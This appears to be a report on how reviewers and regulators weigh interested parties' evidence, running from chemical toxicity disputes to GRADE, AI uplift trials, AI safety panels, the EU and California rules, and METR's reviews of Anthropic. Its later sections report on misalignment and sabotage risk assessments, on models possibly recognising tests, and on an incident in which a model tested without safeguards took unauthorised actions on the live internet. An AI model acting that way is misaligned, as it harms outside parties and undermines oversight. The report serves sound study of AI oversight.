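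Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a laboratory must write a study plan in advance, put one person in charge, keep the raw data and have a separate quality unit check the work. Government inspectors can visit and compare the report with the records. These rules make fraud much harder, but they don't ensure a good study, since a laboratory can keep perfect records while testing a strain of rat that barely responds to the chemical.

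In 1997 Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, scientists at the German chemical company BASF, proposed four categories for judging toxicity studies. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere widely adopted the categories.

| Category | Typical study |
|---|---|
| 1. Reliable without restriction | Follows an official test guideline, preferably under GLP |
| 2. Reliable with restrictions | Departs from the guideline or GLP, but is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
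| 3. Not reliable | Has an unsuitable method or test animal, or too little documentation to be convincing |
| 4. Not assignable | Gives too little detail to judge, as in a short abstract |

Companies pay for guideline studies under GLP because regulators require them. University researchers rarely do them, since GLP is expensive and the guidelines leave little room for new methods. Company studies therefore tend to be rated category 1, and university studies category 2 or 3. Under EU pesticide law, the manufacturer also collects recent journal articles on its product and first assesses their reliability, and regulators then check that assessment.

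### Bisphenol A

The effects of this became clear in a dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. By the end of 2004, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes had counted 115 low-dose animal studies. A significant effect was found in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 funded by industry.

US and European regulators nevertheless gave special weight to two industry-funded studies that followed GLP. Myers, vom Saal and more than 30 colleagues objected in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009). They argued that a result becomes reliable when independent laboratories repeat it with sensitive, up-to-date methods, and that GLP requires neither the replication nor the methods. One of the two studies had used a type of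 rat that is relatively insensitive to oestrogen. In the other, the untreated mice had unusually heavy prostates, which suggested poor dissection to the critics.

Rochelle Tyl, who had led both studies, replied the same year that many university studies used few animals and only one or two doses, and that some injected the chemical although people mostly swallow it. The guideline studies used large groups, many doses and a realistic route of exposure. These are fair points, and small studies with striking results are also the most likely to benefit from publication bias, so the count of 94 to none probably overstates the evidence of harm. But a reviewer can credit particular features of Tyl's studies, such as their size, without treating GLP as a mark of validity.

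In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the daily intake of BPA that it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, relying mainly on immune effects in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. Better appraisal had not produced a consensus, but the two bodies were now arguing about the biology rather than about which laboratories were properly certified.

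### CRED against Klimisch

Ecotoxicologists have tried to replace the Klimisch categories with more specific criteria. CRED, a method for judging studies of chemicals in water, has 20 criteria for a study's reliability and 13 for its relevance to the question, with guidance on each. The Klimisch method has far less guidance on reliability and no criteria for relevance.

Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016) compared the Klimisch and CRED methods in a ring test, in which many people assess the same material. Each of 75 risk assessors from 12 countries judged two of eight studies with the Klimisch method and later judged two others with CRED. Participants found CRED more accurate, more consistent and less dependent on expert judgement, and thought the time it took was practical.

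These were mostly opinions, and the people who ran the test had helped to develop CRED. Nobody knew the correct verdict on each study, so the test could not show that CRED's verdicts were right. It does show that a longer list of specific questions need not deter working assessors, which is encouraging for anyone designing a similar list for AI evaluations. The BPA dispute shows that such a list can also be misused. If regulators automatically preferred system cards that met a reporting standard such as STREAM, they would favour companies with the staff to fill in every item, regardless of how good the tests were.

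### Glyphosate

Two bodies can also disagree because they admitted different studies. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard, and in 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer in people.

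| | IARC | EFSA and the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished company studies | Only if enough detail was public | Yes |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products sold to farmers | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Question | Can it cause cancer under any circumstances? | Can it cause cancer, and is it safe as used? |

In a 2019 paper, Charles Benbrook compared the evidence that IARC and the EPA had used to assess whether glyphosate causes genetic damage. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, and 99% of those found no damage. IARC relied mostly on journal articles, and 83 of the 118 tests in them (70%) found some. Benbrook had worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, the company that developed glyphosate, but anyone can repeat his count from the two agencies' tables.

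The gap does not show which side was right. Companies had an interest in finding no effect, and academics may have struggled to publish studies that found none. Commercial weedkillers also contain other ingredients that may be more toxic than glyphosate, so some of the positive and negative results could both be correct.

IARC's rule also excluded independent evidence. A large US government study of farm workers had unpublished data showing no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most concerned IARC. Reuters reported in 2017 that the scientist who chaired IARC's panel knew of the data and later testified that they would have made the classification less likely. The researchers published their analysis in 2018, three years after IARC's decision. The EPA's approach had its own failure. In 2022 a US appeals court threw out the agency's finding on cancer because the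 agency had not adequately supported it or followed its own guidelines.

Peer review gave readers little protection in this dispute. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which had also published the Klimisch categories, published a review by Williams, Kroes and Munro that found no health risk from glyphosate. It became one of the most cited papers on the subject. In a 2015 email that lawsuits later made public, a Monsanto scientist suggested that company staff write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

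The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its editor cited Monsanto employees' apparent role as unacknowledged co-authors, possible undisclosed payments to the named authors, and a conclusion on cancer that relied solely on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, said that Monsanto's involvement did not amount to authorship and that the acknowledgements had disclosed it.

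The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, and regulators had their own access to company studies. But for 25 years, anyone who ranked sources by where they appeared would have put this review above the company reports it summarised. An AI company's system card at least identifies the company behind it. If a developer supplied the data, funding or first draft for a journal article by academics, a reviewer of AI research should treat the article as carefully as a system card.

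### Notifying studies before they start

The glyphosate dispute also changed EU law. More than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban the weedkiller and stop regulators from relying on studies that manufacturers had commissioned. The European Commission declined to propose a ban but proposed making the evidence public. In March 2019, while legislators were finishing the new rules, an EU court ordered EFSA to release unpublished glyphosate studies it had kept confidential.

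The result, Regulation 2019/1381, has applied since March 2021. It covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that EFSA assesses. When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must notify EFSA of the study's title, scope, laboratory and planned dates before the work starts. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA, so a company cannot easily hide a study by not reporting it.

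When the application arrives, EFSA compares it with the list. If a study is missing from either one and the company has no good reason, EFSA rejects the application. The company can supply what is missing and apply again, but EFSA waits six months before checking the new application. EFSA also publishes the studies, except for details that qualify as confidential, and invites the public to point out other evidence. In cases of serious controversy, the Commission can pay for a study to verify the company's results.

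The public cannot see the list until the company has applied and EFSA has decided what to publish, so a study for a product the company abandons may stay hidden. A title and scope reveal less than a full protocol, and a company could still change its analysis after seeing the data. GLP partly addresses this problem, because the laboratory must keep its original study plan for inspectors.

A six-month delay would be a severe penalty for failing to follow the rules of an AI safety test register, since developers replace their models faster than that. But EFSA can impose this delay only because companies need approval to sell a pesticide. Most countries don't require approval for AI models, so a similar law there would need a penalty that doesn't depend on it.

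## Rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence

After appraising each study and allowing for its likely bias, reviewers still have to state how confident they are in the combined answer. The IPCC uses its own confidence scale for this, while Cochrane and many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) reports that, after 20 years of separate papers, the guidance on GRADE was partly out of date and badly organised. GRADE's developers therefore condensed the essentials into Core GRADE, a seven-part series that the BMJ published in 2025.

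### How GRADE reaches a rating

Reviewers first put their question in PICO form, as Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) explain in the opening paper. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers the next step, choosing the claim whose certainty they will rate. For a filter on dangerous requests, the claim might be that it has any effect, or that it blocks at least 20 more requests in every 100. The same data can strongly support the first claim but only weakly support the second.

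In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), randomised trials start at high certainty. Non-randomised studies start at low certainty, because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for. Reviewers then consider the five reasons Cochrane lists for lowering a rating.

| Reason | What reviewers ask | Example from AI |
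|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Do flaws affect the studies that carry most of the weight? | Graders knew whether the filter was on |
| Inconsistency | Do the results differ without a good explanation? | The filter works in one company's tests and fails in another's |
| Indirectness | Do the studies differ from the question in a way that matters? | The tests used an older model |
| Imprecision | Does the interval include values that would change the conclusion? | The filter might block 2 more requests in 100, or 40 |
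| Publication bias | Are results probably missing because of what they showed? | The company reports only some of its tests |

A serious problem usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies. Epistemonikos' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* lists three reasons to do so: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (more treatment goes with more effect), and biases that would have made the effect look smaller. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can add one level, and a ratio above 5 or below 0.2 can add two, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects that large. A gradient can mislead, as when several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

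Under Core GRADE, reviewers raise a rating only for the first two reasons. They handle the third by not lowering a rating for a bias that would have worked against the finding. The same rule covers a developer's admissions, because the developer has an interest in not making them.

Another exception fits reports of AI incidents. Among more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, 0.85 in 1,000 were admitted to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Guyatt and colleagues treat that rate as high-certainty evidence, even though the study had no comparison group, because perforations almost never happen spontaneously. Similarly, a model that nobody is running cannot break into an outside computer. A search of a developer's logs could therefore give a sound rate without a control group, provided that the search was complete.

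### Where company authorship enters

Peer review is not among the criteria, so a randomised trial starts at high even if it is a preprint, and an observational study starts at low even if it appears in a leading journal. Company authorship is not a criterion either, but it can affect the rating through risk of bias and publication bias.

For risk of bias, Guyatt and colleagues have reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk and add up each group's weight. If the high-risk studies carry more than 55% to 65% of the weight, reviewers pool all the studies and usually lower the certainty rating. If the low-risk studies carry at least 35% to 45%, reviewers compare the two groups. They keep all the studies and do not lower the rating if the results are similar, but use only the low-risk studies if the results differ substantially. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, hospital stays were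 1.0 day shorter in low-risk trials and 4.4 days shorter in high-risk ones, so the reviewers relied on the 1.0-day figure.

This rule could go wrong with AI developers. In the earlier filter example, developers' reports found a cut of 30 percentage points, against 20 in independent studies, and had 80% of the weight. If reviewers classed those reports as high risk, the rule would have them publish the pooled figure of 28 with a lower rating, so a company could control the estimate just by running more prompts. Reviewers can prevent this by including the uncertainty about bias in the weights first. With a spread of 5 points for the developers' bias, their share falls to

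(1 / (2.5² + 5²)) / (1 / (2.5² + 5²) + 1 / 5²) ≈ 44%.

The independent studies then carry enough weight for a comparison. If reviewers judge the two results to be substantially different, they would report 20.

Core GRADE advises reviewers to consider lowering the rating for publication bias when all the studies are small and companies sponsored most of them, as with 11 company-sponsored trials of a haemorrhoid treatment, each with 40 to 234 participants. The size condition makes sense in medicine, where a large trial is hard to hide. But an AI developer can easily keep a large test private, so reviewers of AI evidence should suspect that large tests may be missing too.

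Both routes may miss a company's influence, because GRADE relies on the same standard checks that could not explain the industry bias Lundh and colleagues found.

### The case against ranking evidence

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) that medicine should give up evidence hierarchies, including the most sophisticated ones. A hierarchy ranks studies by one feature of their design, usually randomisation, but a study's value depends on many features and on the question. A careful observational study can be more informative than a careless trial. A scheme can allow for this by letting reviewers move studies up and down, but the ratings then depend mostly on these adjustments, and reviewers have no agreed rule for weighing one adjustment against another.

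The objection applies especially to AI evaluations. When the question is whether a model can do something at all, elicitation matters much more than randomisation. A developer could randomly assign a million prompts to two versions of a filter and make no serious attempt to get past either, and the resulting evidence would still start at high certainty.

GRADE's defenders reply that every scheme requires judgement and that GRADE makes the judgements visible. Reviewers present a summary of findings table that gives the effect and certainty for each important outcome, according to the summary of the sixth Core GRADE paper in HIFA's *BMJ* (2025). A reader who disagrees with the judgement on one criterion can change it and see the effect on the rating.

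But a visible judgement can still be arbitrary. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that classed a study as high risk after one, two and three flawed items respectively. They call a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, and acknowledge that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. A reader who wrote to the BMJ about Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues' *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) complained that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. These are good reasons to treat the starting level as provisional, but weaker reasons to drop the five criteria, since a reviewer who rejected all hierarchies would still have to ask about bias, missing results and chance.

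### Ladders for AI evidence

Several groups have proposed scales made for AI. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates released versions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. It rates each agent from 0 to 3 on 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise never end, and grades the evidence for each rating on a separate scale.

| Level | Evidence | Credit |
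|---|---|---|
| E0 | Assessors could not judge it | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation or a developer's declaration | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that code alone can prove) |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

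The score for a capability is its rating divided by 3, times the credit. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described scores 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate safeguard that assessors can see in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47. A developer could therefore raise its scores by describing its safeguards generously. Naik and colleagues limit this by awarding an agent more than two of the seven possible "stripes" only if runs demonstrate its main safety behaviours, and all seven only if independent tests do.

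They tried the scheme on 30 public agent projects, each judged by a panel of three separate runs of one Claude model. No human raters took part. A second panel that saw the same files gave the same number of stripes to 27 of the 30 projects. When two panels saw different selections of files, they agreed on only 11 of 22 projects, which was no better than chance. The stripes depended heavily on which files the judges saw, and a developer that prepares its own evidence package chooses those files.

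In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) grades claims instead of products to find the strongest claim the evidence permits.

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A possible hypothesis | Consistency with the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computer tests with proper baselines |
| L2 | The team's own experiment supports it | A controlled experiment with statistics |
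| L3 | Outside evidence supports it | Independent data or an independent laboratory |
| L4 | The mechanism is causal | Interventions and negative controls |
| L5 | It holds generally, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| L6 | It is ready for practical use | Proof of safety and effectiveness, with outside validation |

On this ladder, a developer's controlled test of its own safeguard would support an L2 claim, while the claim that the safeguard makes the model safe to release belongs at L6. Li offers the ladder as a template that each field must adapt, not as a tested instrument.

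*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, uses a third scheme. It records how directly each result tests such a system, separately from how close the test came to real use and whether a journal had published the result. The categories are explicitly not a quality ranking. "E1" here means the most direct evidence, while in AgentStripes it means a developer's own statement.

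Of the three, only AgentStripes comes with a test of agreement, and that test compared runs of models from a single family. None of these scales rates a whole body of evidence, as GRADE does. They rate a product, a claim or a single result, but a reviewer with ten conflicting studies needs one rating for all of them together.

### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with access to an AI model. Developers use such trials to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a panel wants to know whether access to a leading model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a set of biological laboratory tasks, compared with internet access alone.

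The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

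Other results suggested a small benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the team added a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Developers' own trials have mostly tested written planning. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written tasks, with or without GPT-4, and found small gains that were not statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a trial in which participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on their written plans as those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as rare and either very short or limited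 to at most ten people.

The table rates the evidence on models from mid-2025, first from the 2026 trial alone and then with the developers' trials pooled in.

| Criterion | 2026 trial alone | With developers' trials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High, if all were randomised |
| Risk of bias | No change | Down one if they dominate: outsiders cannot check the plans or the grading |
| Inconsistency | Not applicable to one trial | Down one: ratios range from 0.79 to about 2.5 |
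| Indirectness | No change | Down one: written plans stand in for laboratory work |
| Imprecision | Down two: only nine successes and a very wide interval | Down one, perhaps two |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Down one: small company trials, and no list of how many took place |
| Final rating | Low | Very low |

The trial does well on risk of bias. The team registered its main outcome in advance, the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model, and the analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. The team changed its statistical test and relaxed one success threshold, but did both before learning which group each participant was in. Participants knew their own group, which could have affected their effort.

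The trial was not fully independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from several developers helped with design and operations. However, funders had no authority over the design, and the analysis code is public. A stricter reviewer might still suspect publication bias, because the main result suits the companies, and would then rate the certainty of this trial's evidence as very low too.

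The developers' trials lower the rating because they address a different question. A reviewer should therefore report them as a separate outcome, "quality of written plans", with its own rating of very low. The 2.5 does not justify raising that rating, because it is a ratio of scores and GRADE's threshold of 2 applies to risk ratios from non-randomised studies. The 2026 trial does not provide a dose-response gradient either, since participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful.

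The rating also depends on the choice of target. The trial's result is a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −10 to 7. If the panel had asked whether access to a model raises completion by 10 points or more, the interval would have excluded an increase that large. A reviewer might then lower the rating only once, for the small number of successes, and conclude with moderate certainty that the models of mid-2025 did not raise completion by that much.

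All these ratings concern old models. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with antibody treatments for COVID-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the treatments reduced deaths, and the WHO recommended them. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer worked well against it. The WHO's panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

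The intervention has changed since the trial began, because developers have several times replaced the language models it started with, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. Newer models are more capable and people have had more practice with them, so the true effect today is probably larger than the one Hong and colleagues measured. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. For current models, a reviewer should lower the rating by at least one more level. That makes it very low for the question about doubling and low at best for the question about 10 points, so a regulator could not take much reassurance from either result.

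Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish, about two and five times the actual rates, respectively. Because so few people finished, the trial was too small. A new trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, and the developers would probably have released newer models before it ended.

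## How AI assessment bodies and regulators use developer evidence

Governments often have to judge current AI models without a trial like the one on laboratory novices, and most of their evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Two international panels now summarise this evidence for governments, and the EU and California have begun to require some of it by law.

### An asterisk for industry sources

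The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) uses an asterisk to mark industry references, which are documents that AI companies published themselves and preprints written largely by their employees. Readers can therefore see which claims depend on an interested party. However, a company's paper can go unmarked once it has passed peer review, even though the company has the same interest in the result.

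An asterisk also doesn't show how far the writers discounted a source. Many policymakers will read only the opening summary, which has no references, so its wording has to make the source clear. Bengio and colleagues do this for cyberattacks, attributing the finding to "security analyses by AI companies". For biological weapons, they report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices, but they don't say who ran the tests. That omission is fairly harmless, since a developer has more reason to hide such a result than to invent it.

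According to the UK government's official notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the principles behind the report include openness, transparency, a range of expertise and evidence-based evaluation. The writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and they can record dissenting views. These aims are sensible, but they are too general to guide a writer in weighing a large test in a system card against a small independent one.

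Companies also comment on the draft. Its 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society groups also reviewed it. The writing team had full discretion over the text and used comments "where appropriate". A developer can correct mistakes about its own models that nobody else would notice, but it can also press for softer wording. Readers could tell which had happened if the comments and replies were public, much as the InterAcademy Council could when it investigated the IPCC's glacier paragraph.

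### The UN panel and its critics

The UN General Assembly created a second body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without the kind of independent assessment that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model's release, and nobody outside the company verifies those thresholds.

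Yet the panel opened its own account of the evidence with benchmark scores. The best GPQA Diamond score had risen from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, and the best FrontierMath score from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A chart based on Epoch AI's data showed the best published score at each date. On the next page, the panel warned that models can memorise the answers to public tests and that many benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish strong models, but it did not apply either warning to the chart.

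Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel could not call developers' self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on the same evidence without explaining how it corrected for the problem.

Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel should have explained its method, but the damage to its capability figures is probably small. Developers' scores on well-known benchmarks have mostly been close to independent ones. Tucker and colleagues also objected to an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, calling such evidence "developer-adjacent". The term fairly describes outside evaluators such as METR, which publishes estimates of this kind and relies on developers for some of its access, but it doesn't show that the estimate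 is wrong. Developers usually want high capability scores, so any bias in these figures would make progress look faster and strengthen the panel's warning that safeguards can't keep up. Relying on developers' tests to conclude that a model is safe would be riskier, because outsiders can't repeat many of those tests.

Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they criticised how little it disclosed. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

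They asked the panel to publish:

- its method for assessing evidence and settling disagreements
- records of its deliberations and its responses to experts
- competing views, with a stated level of confidence in each
- full declarations of interests, backed by a committee that can exclude members from a topic

They also wanted governments to pool their funding and to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate.

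Publishing the method would probably help readers most, because a declaration of interests might show that a member works with a company, but not how the panel treated that company's system card. The article disclosed that the critics had connections of their own. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet, Tech Policy Press, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

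Governments should be wary of treating the two international reports as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel responsible for the second. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers on the first and sit on the panel. The reports may also draw on many of the same system cards, so a mistake in one card could appear in both.

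### What the EU and California require

Regulators can demand evidence that a scientific panel can only request. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives detailed ways to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025.

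The table compares the two sets of rules as originally adopted.

| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers that earn over $500 million a year |
| What the government receives | The developer's safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents |
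| What the public receives | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue |
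| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The EU code gives the regulator more information than SB 53 does, but requires less to be made public. Signatories must send the AI Office their full documents, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Under SB 53, developers can remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security from what they publish online, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

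Neither set of rules requires the approval, advance registration of tests or routine access to raw records that US drug regulation does. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. As adopted, the act gave the Commission its enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026. But the AI Office has to decide which models to investigate, and it may rely mainly on a developer's report to see where the problems are.

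The rules differ most on outside evaluation. A signatory of the EU code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The exception for failed searches could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work. In California, a large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact. This disclosure rule is a weak safeguard, but it gives reviewers useful information about every new model.

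SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives reviewers more reason to believe a published figure, but it probably protects them less against a company that runs five tests and mentions only one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have done some of their closest examination of a developer's evidence by agreement with the developer. In the August risk report, Anthropic used eight main claims to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, focusing on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms. It acknowledged that the models might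 recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material the public version left out. They described their review as "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

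A regulator who heard only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. Suppose that a review like this one would end in agreement 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A regulator who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should then be

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

sure afterwards. METR's reasons are more useful than its verdict. If limited capabilities are what make the models safe, the reassurance may not apply to the next model, even if the company's safeguards stay the same.

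METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with different levels of access.

| Subject of the 2026 review | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | The evidence was generally clear, but some of it needed more analysis |
| Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public materials | The risk was very low, but the report did not establish this |
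| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | The risk was probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| Automated research, August report | The internal report and extensive other data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which someone who has seen only the public version can't do.

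The February case on automated research shows that a confident conclusion can rest on little evidence. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which anticipated the changes Anthropic planned to make. Readers could therefore compare the company's argument before and after criticism, which readers of journal articles can seldom do.

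METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than for its October review. Because of Anthropic's redactions, however, it could show readers less of what it found. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it. A regulator that relies on the assessment should ask to see the private version.

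Evaluators can also help readers by stating that nothing important is missing. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to the conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to guess whether a redaction hides the main evidence.

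In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. The company said evaluators need this access because it can't publish some safety-relevant information, such as details that could help criminals or competitors. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

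Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for such a role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that financial auditors with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

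METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, though nobody can tell whether an evaluator without them would have been harsher. Its lack of authority is harder to dismiss because, unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal power to make Anthropic hand over a document or delay a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's work is valuable as evidence, but a government still needs its own power to act on what METR finds.

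### Government testing

Government institutes can observe a model's behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and was testing it without its cyber safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

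METR's October review could assess only what Anthropic had written about its models, whereas the UK institute observed this behaviour directly. The institute's test does not show how often the model would behave this way for ordinary customers, who use it with safeguards. The incident happened during the institute's own testing, so government control does not make a test safe.

The UK government funds the institute, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. But it has relied on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards, and a company that disliked its results could become less cooperative.

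The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has similar voluntary agreements with American developers. It can also test models with downloadable weights without the developer's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than leading American ones. DeepSeek could not select the tests or veto the results. However, the Commerce Department also promotes American industry, so a reviewer should record that interest as they would a company's.

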